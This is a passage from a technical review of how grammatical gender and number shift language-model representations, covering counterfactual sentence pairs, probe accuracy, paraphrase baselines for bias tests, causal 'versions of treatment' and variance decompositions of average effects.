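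Timkey and van Schijndel recommend this kind of standardization, which also brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. To test whether rogue dimensions affect the model's predictions as much as they affect the cosine, they set one dimension at a time to zero and measured the change in the predictions. The dimensions that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

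However, rogue dimensions also carry information. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) traces dimensions with extreme values in the last layer of many modern models to a tendency to predict common words. An attribute could have a real effect on such a dimension, for instance if the masculine form of a noun is more common than the feminine. The cosine is therefore worth reporting both with and without standardization. If the two values differ greatly, a few dimensions are responsible, and the researcher can examine gender's effect on each.

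### Results for multilingual BERT

Amini and colleagues compared the directions of their estimates for multilingual BERT. The paired estimates from AnCora and GSD agreed closely with each other but poorly with the estimates from templates.

The agreement between treebanks suggests that the average does not depend much on which ordinary sentences the researcher collects. But the same program edited both treebanks, and most of the gender edits in both turned masculine nouns into feminine ones. Any systematic mistakes would bias both estimates in the same direction, so part of the agreement could come from shared mistakes rather than the effect of gender.

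The disagreement with templates could come from the templates' mostly occupational nouns, their few repeated constructions, or the machine translation. The cosine does not show which matters most.

The table lists the other cosines. The last two rows compare paired estimates for different parts of speech, because changing a noun's gender or number also changes the vectors of its adjectives and determiners (words such as *el* and *una*).

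| Comparison | Gender | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Paired and unpaired estimates for focus nouns | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Focus nouns and adjectives | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Focus nouns and determiners | 0.58 | 0.59 |

For gender, the unpaired difference is 37 degrees from the paired estimate, and 36% of its squared length is perpendicular to that estimate. For number, the angle is 16 degrees and the share is 8%. This suggests that confounding matters much less for number, probably because most nouns appear in both singular and plural whatever the topic.

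Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.96 could be sampling error. In AnCora's training and development data, the unpaired gender difference relies on an average over only 203 feminine nouns. If noun vectors vary equally in both datasets and we ignore repeated lemmas, sampling error adds V/1,029 + V/203 to the squared length of the unpaired difference for gender and V/14,602 + V/6,692 for number. The first is about 27 times the second. A cosine with the half-sample correction would show how much of the 36% is confounding. Until someone computes it, the ranking of gender and number is more believable than the size of the gap.

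The cosines for adjectives are high enough to suggest that the model represents gender similarly on a noun and on the adjective that agrees with it. But removing the noun direction would still leave 26% of the squared length of the average effect on adjectives, and 66% for determiners. Removing the noun direction alone is therefore not a reliable way to remove gender from a whole sentence.

Determiners may differ because there are so few of them. An average over nouns combines hundreds of words, so features peculiar to one word tend to cancel out. An average over determiners consists largely of *el* minus *la* and *un* minus *una*, so it also includes whatever else distinguishes those words. This would also explain why gender and number have almost the same cosine, but nobody seems to have tested this guess.

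### The probe experiment

Amini and colleagues also used their counterfactual sentences to test probes. They trained classifiers to predict the focus noun's gender from a single vector for the whole sentence. Accuracy fell from above 90% on the original corpus to about 60% after they included the counterfactual sentences.

When the counterfactual sentences are included, every topic appears equally often with each gender, so the probe can't use topic to predict gender. It has to rely on the words that change, and a vector for a whole sentence may preserve little information about one article and one noun ending.

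But the fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% exaggerates the change, because adding the counterfactual sentences also balances the genders. AnCora's test data has 107 masculine focus nouns and 21 feminine ones, so a trivial classifier that always answered "masculine" would be right 84% of the time. Once each sentence has a partner of the other gender, the same classifier scores exactly 50%. The probe's advantage over it was a little more than 6 points before and about 10 points after. A fairer measure is the share of the trivial classifier's errors that the probe avoids, which falls from 39% to 20%. By this measure, the vectors still look less informative after the change.

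The balanced version of the data avoids this problem, and Amini and colleagues saw similar results on it. The trivial classifier scores 50% there with or without the counterfactual sentences, so a fall from 90% to 60% would be strong evidence that the original probe depended on topic and other correlated clues.

Mistakes in the edited sentences could also have lowered the accuracy, since a feminine noun with a masculine adjective gives the probe conflicting information. Traces of editing could have raised it. In the AnCora training and development data, the program produced 84% of the feminine versions, and 84% of the masculine versions are original text, so a probe that detected edited text perfectly could reach 84% accuracy without using any information about gender. The actual accuracy was far lower, which suggests that the edits did not leave easily detectable traces in these vectors.

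A common check on probes would not have revealed the dependence on topic. Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the original may be memorising words. This test catches memorisation, but a probe that relies on the topic to predict gender still passes, because the topic doesn't help predict a random label.

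The experiment shows that accuracy can exceed 90% even with little information about the noun's gender itself. The noun's own vector may still encode gender clearly even if a summary of the whole sentence does not, so the experiment doesn't show that the model loses this information.

A probe can also supply a direction, perpendicular to the boundary it draws between the genders. Xiao and Li compared such directions with the unpaired difference for removing gender from the vectors of inanimate nouns. The unpaired difference removed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, against 77% and 44% for two kinds of probe. This test is almost bound to favour the unpaired difference, because the gap is itself a difference between averages. It still shows that a probe's direction can be quite different from the direction in which the average vector moves.

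### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and nobody appears to have repeated the paired estimate on a current one. The closest work is by Li and Subramani, who tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in six languages, though not Spanish. Probes on a word's own vector predicted its inflection with more than 90% accuracy at most layers in every language except Turkish, where accuracy was between 80% and 90%.

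They also computed unpaired differences between inflections, such as singular and plural, but had no counterfactual sentences to check for confounding. If the cosine of 0.96 for number in multilingual BERT also held in the newer models, the unpaired difference would be a good substitute for the paired one. No one has checked this, and for gender the substitute was worse even in multilingual BERT.

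In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used a different method to study English number in a small model, Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a vector into a short list of active features from a much larger set. Removing the "plural" features from a plural subject made the model continue with a singular verb, and adding them to a singular subject made it continue with a plural verb. The "singular" features had less influence. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the small model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of a mark. The average treatment effect could not have shown this, because subtracting the plural vector from the singular one gives the same kind of result whether the model adds something to plurals,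 to singulars, or to both.

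## Separating the attribute from the edit that changes it

Changing *programador* to *programadora* changes the noun's gender, but also its spelling, the sex of the person it describes and perhaps the number of tokens. The difference between the two representations is the combined effect of all these changes, so calling it "the effect of gender" requires an assumption about the other changes. Epidemiologists are familiar with this problem because medical treatments often come in several versions.

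### Versions of a treatment

The effect of Zeus's heart transplant depended on the surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, state the general condition for avoiding this problem. With Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome under version k of treatment a, such as surgery by surgeon k, it is:

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every patient, every treatment a and every pair of versions k and k′

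VanderWeele named this condition treatment variation irrelevance in 2009. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes it as an exposure having the same effect on a person regardless of how the person came to be exposed.

The condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For a female judge, the choice between *la juez* and *la jueza* hardly affects whom a Spanish reader has in mind, but it does affect BERT's vector for the noun, because the two forms start from different stored vectors.

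VanderWeele and Hernan prove that if the condition fails, the usual estimate still compares the treatments as people would receive them, with each patient getting the surgeon they would have been assigned. This requires adjusting for anything that affects both whether a patient has surgery and who performs it, such as a health plan. The estimate is useful to a patient who can't choose a surgeon, but it could change if the hospital assigned its surgeons differently.

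A corpus average ψ also depends on how the edit is made. In sentences that were originally about a female judge, the writer chose between *juez* and *jueza*. In sentences edited from a male judge to a female one, the editing program's rule determines the word, presumably the same one every time. A different rule would give a different ψ, even with the same corpus and network.

Pearl, in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, rejects part of this account. Under the consistency rule, a person's potential outcome under the treatment they received equals the outcome they had. VanderWeele and others treat the rule as an assumption that side effects can violate. Pearl argues that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no change when versions of a treatment have side effects. The dispute matters little here, because the researcher has to choose between *juez* and *jueza*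 either way.

### What changes along with the gender

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to edited prompts in *Compared to What?*. We know exactly which tokens an edit replaces, but the edit alters vocabulary, grammar and token statistics along with the intended attribute, and the change in output does not show which of these differences caused it. Yang, Levy and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term they take from Hernán and VanderWeele.

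Agreement is a part of the compound that belongs to grammatical gender on any definition, because linguists tell a noun's gender by the articles and adjectives it takes. It is less clear whether the noun's own ending belongs too. The *-a* of *programadora* is the usual way to mark the feminine, but *estudiante* (student) keeps the same ending whether it takes *el* for a man or *la* for a woman.

Inanimate nouns have a grammatical gender but no sex, and many scholars consider their gender arbitrary. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* quotes the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who in 1933 saw "no practical criterion" for determining a noun's gender in German, French or Latin. For most nouns that describe people, though, changing the gender also changes the sex of the person. The change isn't symmetrical, because Spanish also uses the masculine for people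 in general. A manual that begins *El programador debe…* (The programmer must…) is addressed to every programmer, while the feminine version is about a woman.

An experiment by Amini and colleagues suggests that sex is a large part of the compound. They compared RoBERTa's probabilities for 30 masked adjectives and found that *hermoso* (beautiful) was more likely with feminine nouns and *racional* (rational) with masculine ones. *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* found almost no link between an inanimate noun's gender and the adjectives used with it after adjusting for meaning. The comparison is loose because that study measured what people write rather than what a model predicts. Still, if grammar alone made "beautiful" more likely with feminine nouns, it should do so at least slightly for inanimate ones.

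Whether to count sex as part of the attribute depends on the purpose. Someone studying stereotypes wants to include it, but someone studying how a network handles agreement does not, and should report the effect for animate nouns as the combined effect of gender and sex.

Token count and frequency belong to neither the attribute nor the edit. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found that a translation system's tokenizer split feminine profession names into more tokens than masculine ones and left few feminine names whole. The gap was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine sometimes replaces an ending instead of adding one, as in *consejero* and *consejera* (adviser). Feminine forms are probably split more because they are rarer in the training text. If so, choosing nouns whose two forms have equal token counts may still leave a difference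 in frequency.

Comparing nouns with opposite frequency imbalances helps correct for frequency. Suppose *programador* is four times as common as *programadora*, while *enfermera* is four times as common as *enfermero*. If one number in Δ is 1.8 for the programmer and 1.2 for the nurse, and frequency has the same influence on both, then the effect at equal frequency is 1.5. With many nouns, the researcher can fit a line relating Δ to the logarithm of the frequency ratio and use it to estimate Δ when the two forms are equally common. But nouns that are more common in the feminine tend to name jobs that people associate with women, so the adjustment may also remove part of a stereotype's effect.

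### Pairs that leave something out

The table lists comparisons that hold some parts of the compound fixed.

| Comparison | Sex of the person | Noun's spelling, tokens and frequency | Agreeing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *programador* and *programadora* | Changes | Change | Change |
| *el estudiante* and *la estudiante* | Changes | Same | Change |
| *programador* and *programadora*, both masked | Changes, by implication | Hidden | Change |
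| *víctima*, for a man and for a woman | Changes | Same | Same |
| Masculine and feminine inanimate nouns | None | Differ, as does the lemma | Differ |

Masking removes the most side effects for the least work, as long as both versions have the same number of masks. If *programadora* needs three masks and *programador* two, the count gives the network information about the hidden word. When Amini and colleagues masked focus nouns, RoBERTa's predictions for the blank still changed with the gender of the surrounding words, and changed more with grammatical number. Agreement therefore has an effect even without the noun's ending. However, a vector at a mask represents an expectation about a missing noun, which may differ from the representation of a noun that is present. Masking the noun also leaves the articles different in form and frequency.

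With *estudiante*, the noun stays visible and its stored vector doesn't change, so Δ is zero before the first layer and any later difference comes from the agreeing words. *Víctima* can isolate sex because it stays feminine whether the person is a man or a woman, as in *Juan fue la víctima del robo* and *Juana fue la víctima del robo* (Juan/Juana was the victim of the robbery).

Suppose the first number in a vector responds to grammatical gender and the second to sex. The programmer pair gives a difference of (1, 2) and the victim pair gives (0, 2). Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves (1, 0), the effect of grammatical gender. This works only if the two effects add up and sex has the same effect on both nouns. The names also add differences of their own, so a researcher would need many names and several nouns like *víctima*.

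### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

These side effects are all specific to gender edits, but a model's output may change after almost any edit. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a harmless edit of about the same size.

Their simplest experiment used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should not matter, and swapped every gendered word. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time. To check whether this was gender bias or a response to any edit, they also paraphrased one sentence of each original question, changing a similar share of the tokens. With the paraphrases, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, 7.4% of the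 time for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases, but this small difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

Matching the size of the edits is important because a heavy paraphrase would make almost any small edit look harmless by comparison. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%.

Yang and colleagues next re-examined MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. It has 100 case descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. Testing four kinds of edit on each question, with two Llama models and five measures of change, gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 showed a significant difference between the edits and matched paraphrases.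 All 5 involved expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", in the smaller model, and none involved gender.

Random variation would have been a weaker baseline than paraphrasing. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so answers can vary even when the prompt does not. The effect of the edit exceeded this random variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

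A test that rejects nearly everything might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues checked it with an edit that should change the answer. They swapped the gendered words and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far above the paraphrase baseline. They also added one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no excess over the baseline and the fifth was borderline. The larger model showed little effect.

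The method also found a real gender effect. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had and recorded the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse". Making the subject of a biography female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, because the log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The shift was still clear because its direction was so consistent.

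Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrases in their baseline may alter the meaning. In a medical case, a small change of wording can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. The baseline then includes real effects of meaning, so the edit under study must have a larger effect to stand out from it. They therefore interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from the baseline" rather than "no effect".

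This distinction would remain even if the paraphrase were perfect. If a gender swap changes 14.9% of a model's diagnoses, those patients would have received different diagnoses with different pronouns, regardless of how many diagnoses paraphrasing changes. The paraphrase baseline shows only that the model is not especially sensitive to gender. That undermines a claim about how the model treats women, but it doesn't make the diagnoses more reliable.

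### The same comparison on vectors

Yang and colleagues measured outputs, and no published study appears to have made the same comparison on representations. When Amini and colleagues examined how much of the variation in Δ lies along a few directions, they used random vectors and vectors from networks with random weights as baselines. These baselines help rule out chance and the network's architecture as explanations, but they do not show how a trained network's vectors respond to an edit that does not change gender.

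What follows is therefore a proposal. The gender edit changes *El psicólogo famoso escribió el libro* (The famous psychologist wrote the book) to *La psicóloga famosa escribió el libro*. A harmless edit might change it to *El sicólogo célebre redactó el libro*, using an accepted alternative spelling of "psychologist" and near-synonyms for "famous" and "wrote". Each edit changes three words, including the noun.

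1. Write both edits for every sentence, matching the number of tokens changed.
2. Run the original and the two edited versions through the model, and record the noun's vector from the same layer each time.
3. Calculate Δ for the gender edit and a corresponding difference for the harmless edit.
4. Compare the lengths of the two differences sentence by sentence, resampling by lemma to find the margin of error.
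5. Compare how consistently the differences of each kind point in one direction.

Matching the token count is not enough, because the noun's vector depends more on the noun than on distant words, especially in early layers. A paraphrase that left *psicólogo* unchanged would therefore be too weak a baseline. But few nouns have a second spelling to use instead, so for most sentences it is better to mask the noun in all versions and match the changes made to the surrounding words. The objection about meaning also applies, since *redactó* is closer to "drafted" than to "wrote".

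### Length and direction

For the fifth step, the researcher needs a measure of consistency. The half-sample correction described earlier estimates the squared length of the true average effect. Dividing it by the mean squared length of the individual effects gives:

consistency = [(N × ‖ψ̂‖² − m) ÷ (N − 1)] ÷ m

The result is 1 if every pair has the same Δ, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. For the four pairs in the earlier example, it is 1.83 ÷ 3.5, or 0.52. If several sentences share a lemma, only products between different lemmas should count.

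Differences that share a consistent direction are less likely to arise by accident than differences that are merely long, because unrelated disturbances add to the average length of the differences but cancel when the researcher averages the difference vectors.

Suppose gender edits and harmless edits each move the noun's vector 10 units. Every gender edit moves it 3 units in a shared direction and about 9.5 units at right angles to that, in a direction that varies from edit to edit. The harmless edits have no shared direction. The individual differences have the same length for both kinds of edit, but their averages do not. Over 1,000 independent pairs of each kind, the average difference has a length of about √(9 + 91/1,000) = 3.0 for gender edits and about √(100/1,000) = 0.3 for harmless edits.

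The effect in Bias in Bios was of this kind, small in each case but in the same direction. All five measures in MedPerturb ignored direction and could have missed such an effect, so the absence of a gender effect there is weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and colleagues also used measures that ignored direction on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about decisions such as loans. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of answering "yes" by 1.00 on average. This change was not distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase, though a signed test might have given a different result.

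Differences between paired sentences can still point in a consistent direction when gender has no effect. If a program writes most of the feminine sentences, traces of editing will point the same way in most pairs. For the biographies, Yang and colleagues coded a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, so that anything common to both swaps tends to cancel. Using equal numbers of masculine and feminine originals does the same for Δ. The harmless edits also need a fixed order of subtraction, such as original minus edited, because a random order would erase any direction that editing itself produces.

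Consistency also doesn't separate gender from the changes that regularly accompany it. The ending *-a*, the article *la*, the lower frequency of many feminine forms and the sex of the person recur from pair to pair, so averaging keeps their effects just as it keeps gender's. The harmless baseline can rule out general sensitivity to edits, but the researcher needs the comparisons in the table to test these other changes. If *estudiante*, the masked nouns and *programador* all gave nearly the same direction, the noun's ending and frequency could not be its main source. Sex could still be, because it changes in all three.

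## How well the average describes individual words

Suppose gender changes the vectors of two nouns by (2, 0) and (1, 0). The average effect, ψ, is (1.5, 0), which is fairly close to both. If the effects were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), ψ would be zero, even though gender changed both vectors a lot. Readers therefore can't tell from ψ alone how well it describes individual words.

### The average and the spread around it

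Each individual effect Δ is the average ψ plus a remainder e, which is specific to that noun in that sentence. The squared length of Δ is then:

‖Δ‖² = ‖ψ‖² + 2ψ·e + ‖e‖²

The remainders average to zero because ψ is the average of the effects, so the middle term disappears when we average over all the pairs. The mean of ‖e‖² is the total variance of Δ, written V in the earlier formula for sampling error. This leaves:

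mean ‖Δ‖² = ‖ψ‖² + V

If an attribute's effects on two words are (2, 0) and (1, 0), their squared lengths are 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5. The average effect, (1.5, 0), has a squared length of 2.25, so it accounts for 90% of that mean. The other 0.25 comes from the remainders, which are the differences between each word's effect and the average. If the effects are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is (0, 0), and the remainders account for the entire mean squared length of 4.

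The ratio ‖ψ‖² ÷ mean ‖Δ‖² is the consistency from the previous section, without the correction for a limited sample. With a million pairs, a researcher could measure ψ almost perfectly and still find a small ratio, which would mean that ψ resembles few of the individual effects.

A model could produce individual effects that cancel completely in the average. Suppose one number in a noun's vector records whether the person's gender is the usual one for the job, with +1 for usual and −1 for unusual. A male programmer gets +1 and a female programmer −1, so changing the person from female to male has an effect of +2. For nurses the values are reversed and the effect is −2. In a corpus with equal numbers of sentences about each job, the average effect is zero, although the number depends on gender in every sentence. If 90% of the sentences were about nurses, the average would be 0.9 × (−2) +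 0.1 × 2 = −1.6, which would wrongly suggest that the number responds to masculine nouns in the same way whatever the job.

### Differences between words and between sentences

The variance arises because effects can differ between nouns and, for the same noun, between sentences. For example, of the four effects used earlier to correct the length of an average, two could come from sentences about a nurse and two from sentences about a programmer.

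| Lemma | Effect in first sentence | Effect in second sentence | Average for the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Programmer | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The mean squared length of the sentences' effects is 3.5, which is the sum of three parts. The overall average, (1.5, 0), contributes 2.25. Each lemma's average is 0.5 away from the overall average, which contributes 0.25. Each sentence's effect is 1 away from its lemma's average, which contributes 1.

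Most of the variance is between sentences with the same noun, so a separate average for each noun would not describe the words much better than ψ does.

### Using the average in place of the counterfactual

Amini and colleagues tested whether ψ can substitute for an individual effect in XLM-RoBERTa. They subtracted ψ from the masculine vector to imitate a change from masculine to feminine, and added it to the feminine vector to imitate the opposite change. They then compared the model's predictions from the altered vector with its predictions from the real counterfactual sentence.

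The programmer in the earlier example had a masculine vector of (1, 3) and a feminine vector of (0, 3). Subtracting the average effect ψ, which is (1.5, 0), from the masculine vector gives (−0.5, 3), an error of 0.5 from the real feminine vector. The error is always the difference between ψ and the noun's own effect, so its mean squared length is V. Leaving the masculine vectors unchanged would give a mean squared error of ‖ψ‖² + V. For the same pairs, subtracting any other single vector c gives a larger mean squared error than subtracting ψ, namely V + ‖ψ − c‖².

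Amini and colleagues compared predictions instead of vectors. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The table gives their results for gender.

| Word | Divergence with the original vector | Divergence after adding or subtracting ψ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners | 4.85 | 0.67 | 86% |
| Adjectives | 2.29 | 0.90 | 61% |
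| Nouns | 3.75 | 1.53 | 59% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence normally can't exceed 1, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, so these values must be on some other scale. They can be compared with each other but not with divergences from other studies. The percentages in the last column are correct only if the scale is a fixed multiple of the usual one.

The average works best for determiners, probably because there are so few of them. When most of the pairs are *el* and *la* or *un* and *una*, one vector can come close to every individual effect. Nouns vary more, and the change from *programador* to *programadora* may differ from the change from *actor* to *actriz*. A single vector still removes more than half of the divergence.

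For number, the unpaired difference gave slightly better predictions than the paired estimate, ψ. ψ is the single vector that minimizes the average squared distance on the pairs that produced it, but it need not give the closest predictions, because the step from a vector to a set of probabilities is not linear. The two estimates also point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96 in multilingual BERT, so a small difference in length could decide which one does better. The result is another sign that confounding matters little for number. It doesn't show that the unpaired difference is a better estimate of the effect of number, because a vector that also captured some change of topic could still produce good predictions.

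The real counterfactuals in this test came from the editing program, whose gender edits were wrong in 24% of the checked sentences. Some of the remaining divergence may therefore come from these errors rather than from differences between nouns.

### How much of the variation lies in one direction

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Amini and colleagues applied it to the variation within pairs. Centring each pair on its own midpoint puts the masculine vector at +Δ/2 and the feminine vector at −Δ/2. This removes differences between professions and topics, leaving only the changes that the edits produced.

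In BERT and RoBERTa, the first component explained about 20% of this variation. In GPT-2, one or two components explained more than half. The first component pointed in nearly the same direction as ψ, with a cosine of about 0.99.

One control was a set of random vectors. If all 768 numbers varied independently and equally, the first component for 1,232 pairs would explain about 0.4% of the variation, so 20% is about fifty times what chance would produce. The other control, a network with random weights, is needed because even an untrained network receives *el* in one sentence and *la* in the other, which could create a shared direction without any learning.

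The 20% also puts a limit on how well ψ can describe individual effects. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along ψ. The share of the variation along u is the mean of (u·Δ)² divided by the mean of ‖Δ‖². The identity from the start of this section applies to this single direction too:

mean (u·Δ)² = ‖ψ‖² + variance of Δ along u

The share along u is therefore at least ‖ψ‖² ÷ mean ‖Δ‖². No direction has a larger share than the first component, which gives:

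‖ψ‖² ÷ mean ‖Δ‖² ≤ share of the first component ≈ 0.2

In BERT and RoBERTa, the average accounts for at most about a fifth of the mean squared individual effect. This is an inference from the published shares, not a figure that Amini and colleagues report, and it depends on each pair being centred on its own midpoint. The more the effects vary along ψ, the lower the true share. For example, if their standard deviation in that direction were half the length of ψ, the average would account for about 0.2 ÷ 1.25, or 16%.

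If all the individual effects had the same length, a share of 20% would mean a typical cosine of √0.2, or about 0.45, between an effect and the first component, which is an angle of about 63 degrees. The average may be the best single description of how gender changes a noun's vector in these models, but most of the change in any one noun is in other directions.

Besides differences between words, that 80% includes the effects of faulty edits, nouns that the tokenizer splits differently in the two genders, and sentences that make little sense in one gender. A researcher could find out how much these contribute by repeating the analysis on pairs that a native speaker had corrected.

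GPT-2's higher share has at least two possible explanations. An edit reaches GPT-2's vector for a noun through fewer routes, mainly the article and the noun's ending. Rogue dimensions could also make the effects look more alike than they are. Repeating the analysis on standardized vectors would help distinguish between the two explanations.

In RoBERTa, ψ accounts for a fifth or less of the squared length of the effects in one experiment, yet it removed more than half of the divergence in the predictions for nouns in the other. Both results can be correct if the predictions depend more on the direction of ψ than on most of the other directions in which the vectors change. Squared length counts every direction equally, so a low share does not show that ψ has little effect on the predictions.

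### Shared and word-specific parts in newer work

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the difference between two grammatical categories in English is the same for every word. It studies words such as *walk*, which can be a noun or a verb, and nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. The study uses 41,095 sentences from six treebanks and keeps only words that appear at least ten times in each category, leaving 78 words for part of speech and 49 for grammatical role.

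For each word, they averaged its vectors in each category and split the averages into parts:

average vector of a word in a category = overall average + word part + class part + interaction

The word part is what *walk* has in common across its uses as a noun and a verb. The class part is what all the verbs share. The interaction is the remainder, which is specific to *walk* as a verb.

The class part and the interaction correspond to the two terms of the variance identity. Suppose the difference between noun and verb is (2, 0) for *walk* and (1, 0) for *run*. The average difference is (1.5, 0), and half of it, (0.75, 0), is the class part for nouns. The interactions for the two nouns are (0.25, 0) and (−0.25, 0). The squared length is 0.5625 for the class part and 0.0625 for each interaction, so the class part makes up 90% of the total for each noun. The variance identity gives the same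 share, since the squared length of the average difference is 2.25 and the mean squared length of the individual differences is 2.5.

Houghton and colleagues measured six models from two families. The OPT-BabyLM models were trained on roughly as much text as a child might encounter, and the Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens. The table shows each part's size in the last hidden layer as a percentage of the three combined.

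| Model | Part of speech: word | Part of speech: class | Part of speech: interaction | Role: word | Role: class | Role: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 89.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 89.4 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8 | 7.7 | 23.5 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6 | 9.5 | 24.8 | 83.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
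| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0 | 8.4 | 24.6 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

The share of the difference that the average accounts for is the class part divided by the sum of the class part and the interaction. Houghton and colleagues do not report this share, but it can be calculated from the sizes of the two parts. It is between 25% and 41% for part of speech and between 37% and 52% for grammatical role. In most of these models, the average difference between the categories accounts for less than half of the difference for a typical word.

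These shares are higher than the limit of about a fifth for gender, but the two are not directly comparable. Houghton and colleagues first averaged each word over many sentences, which removes most of the variation between sentences. For single occurrences, they found that the three parts together explained less than half of the differences between vectors, and 56% to 72% of the differences were specific to the context.

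They also corrected for sampling error by splitting each word's sentences into halves and taking dot products, as described earlier for the length of ψ. They tested this method on artificial vectors with known parts. When the interaction's true size was 10%, the median measurement was 10.07%.

#### Growth through the layers

The interaction was less than 1% in every model before the first layer and grew to between 5% and 24% by the last. The class part also grew. This growth is expected from the design, because each item was a single spelling. *Walk* starts with the same stored vector whether it is a noun or a verb, and the model can distinguish the two only by combining it with other words.

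The pattern for gender should be different, because *programador* and *programadora* start with different stored vectors, and the difference between them is already partly specific to that noun. So word-specific effects would be present from the beginning, but nobody appears to have measured whether they grow or shrink in later layers.

Some of the interaction may come from the way networks compute rather than from the language. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they could set the size of each part. In some of these languages the interaction was zero, so the word and the category fully predicted the properties of a word in that category. Networks with a nonlinear layer still developed a small interaction, which purely linear networks cannot do. Its median size was 0.6% in the widest networks, and it was distinguishable from zero in 45% of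 runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A spread in Δ therefore doesn't prove that the attribute means something different for each noun.

#### What remains after removing the average

Houghton and colleagues next removed the shared class direction from every vector and trained a classifier for each word on what was left. In the largest Pythia model, the classifiers still distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy, and its subject uses from its object uses with 84% accuracy. In the largest BabyLM model, the accuracies were 90% and 80%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%.

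Suppose gender changes one noun's vector by (1, 1) and another's by (1, −1). The average effect is (1, 0), and removing it means deleting the first number. The second number still separates masculine from feminine perfectly for each noun, but with opposite signs, so a single threshold for both nouns would fail. Someone who removed the average effect from a model's vectors and then tested one classifier on all nouns together could wrongly conclude that gender was gone.

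Unlike counterfactual pairs, *walk* as a noun and *walk* as a verb in this study come from different sentences that people wrote, so the comparison has the same weakness as the unpaired difference. Houghton and colleagues checked for this by training a simple model to predict each word's vector from the vector of the word before it. The preceding context explained only 8% to 21% of the interaction in the last layer. This makes context an unlikely explanation for most of the interaction, but the check can't detect a topic that changes how the network processes the word itself. The noun and the verb can also differ in meaning by more than their part of speech.

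No one seems to have done the same decomposition with paired sentences for gender or number. Doing so would require several sentences for each lemma, and AnCora's number data should provide these for many nouns.

### Averages for groups of words

A researcher can compute averages for groups of similar nouns, as a compromise between one average for the whole vocabulary and a separate average for each noun. Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022) tried this for English plurals in *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*. They used 14,699 pairs such as *pen* and *pens*, with vectors from word2vec, an older system that stores a fixed vector for each word form.

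Subtracting the singular vector from the plural one gave differences with a median length of 2.88 and a range of 1.1 to 6.8. The average difference had a length of 0.64, shorter than any individual difference. The average accounts for roughly 5% of the squared length of a difference of median length (0.64² ÷ 2.88²).

However, the differences tended to be similar for words with related meanings, such as words for people or words for animals. Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues therefore divided 11,749 of the nouns into 411 classes, such as fruit and vehicles, and computed an average for each. These class averages had a mean length of 1.2, almost twice that of the overall average. To predict a plural, they added an average to the singular noun's vector and looked for the nearest words. The correct plural was among the nearest two for 79% of nouns with the class averages, 70% with the overall average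 and 61% with nothing added.

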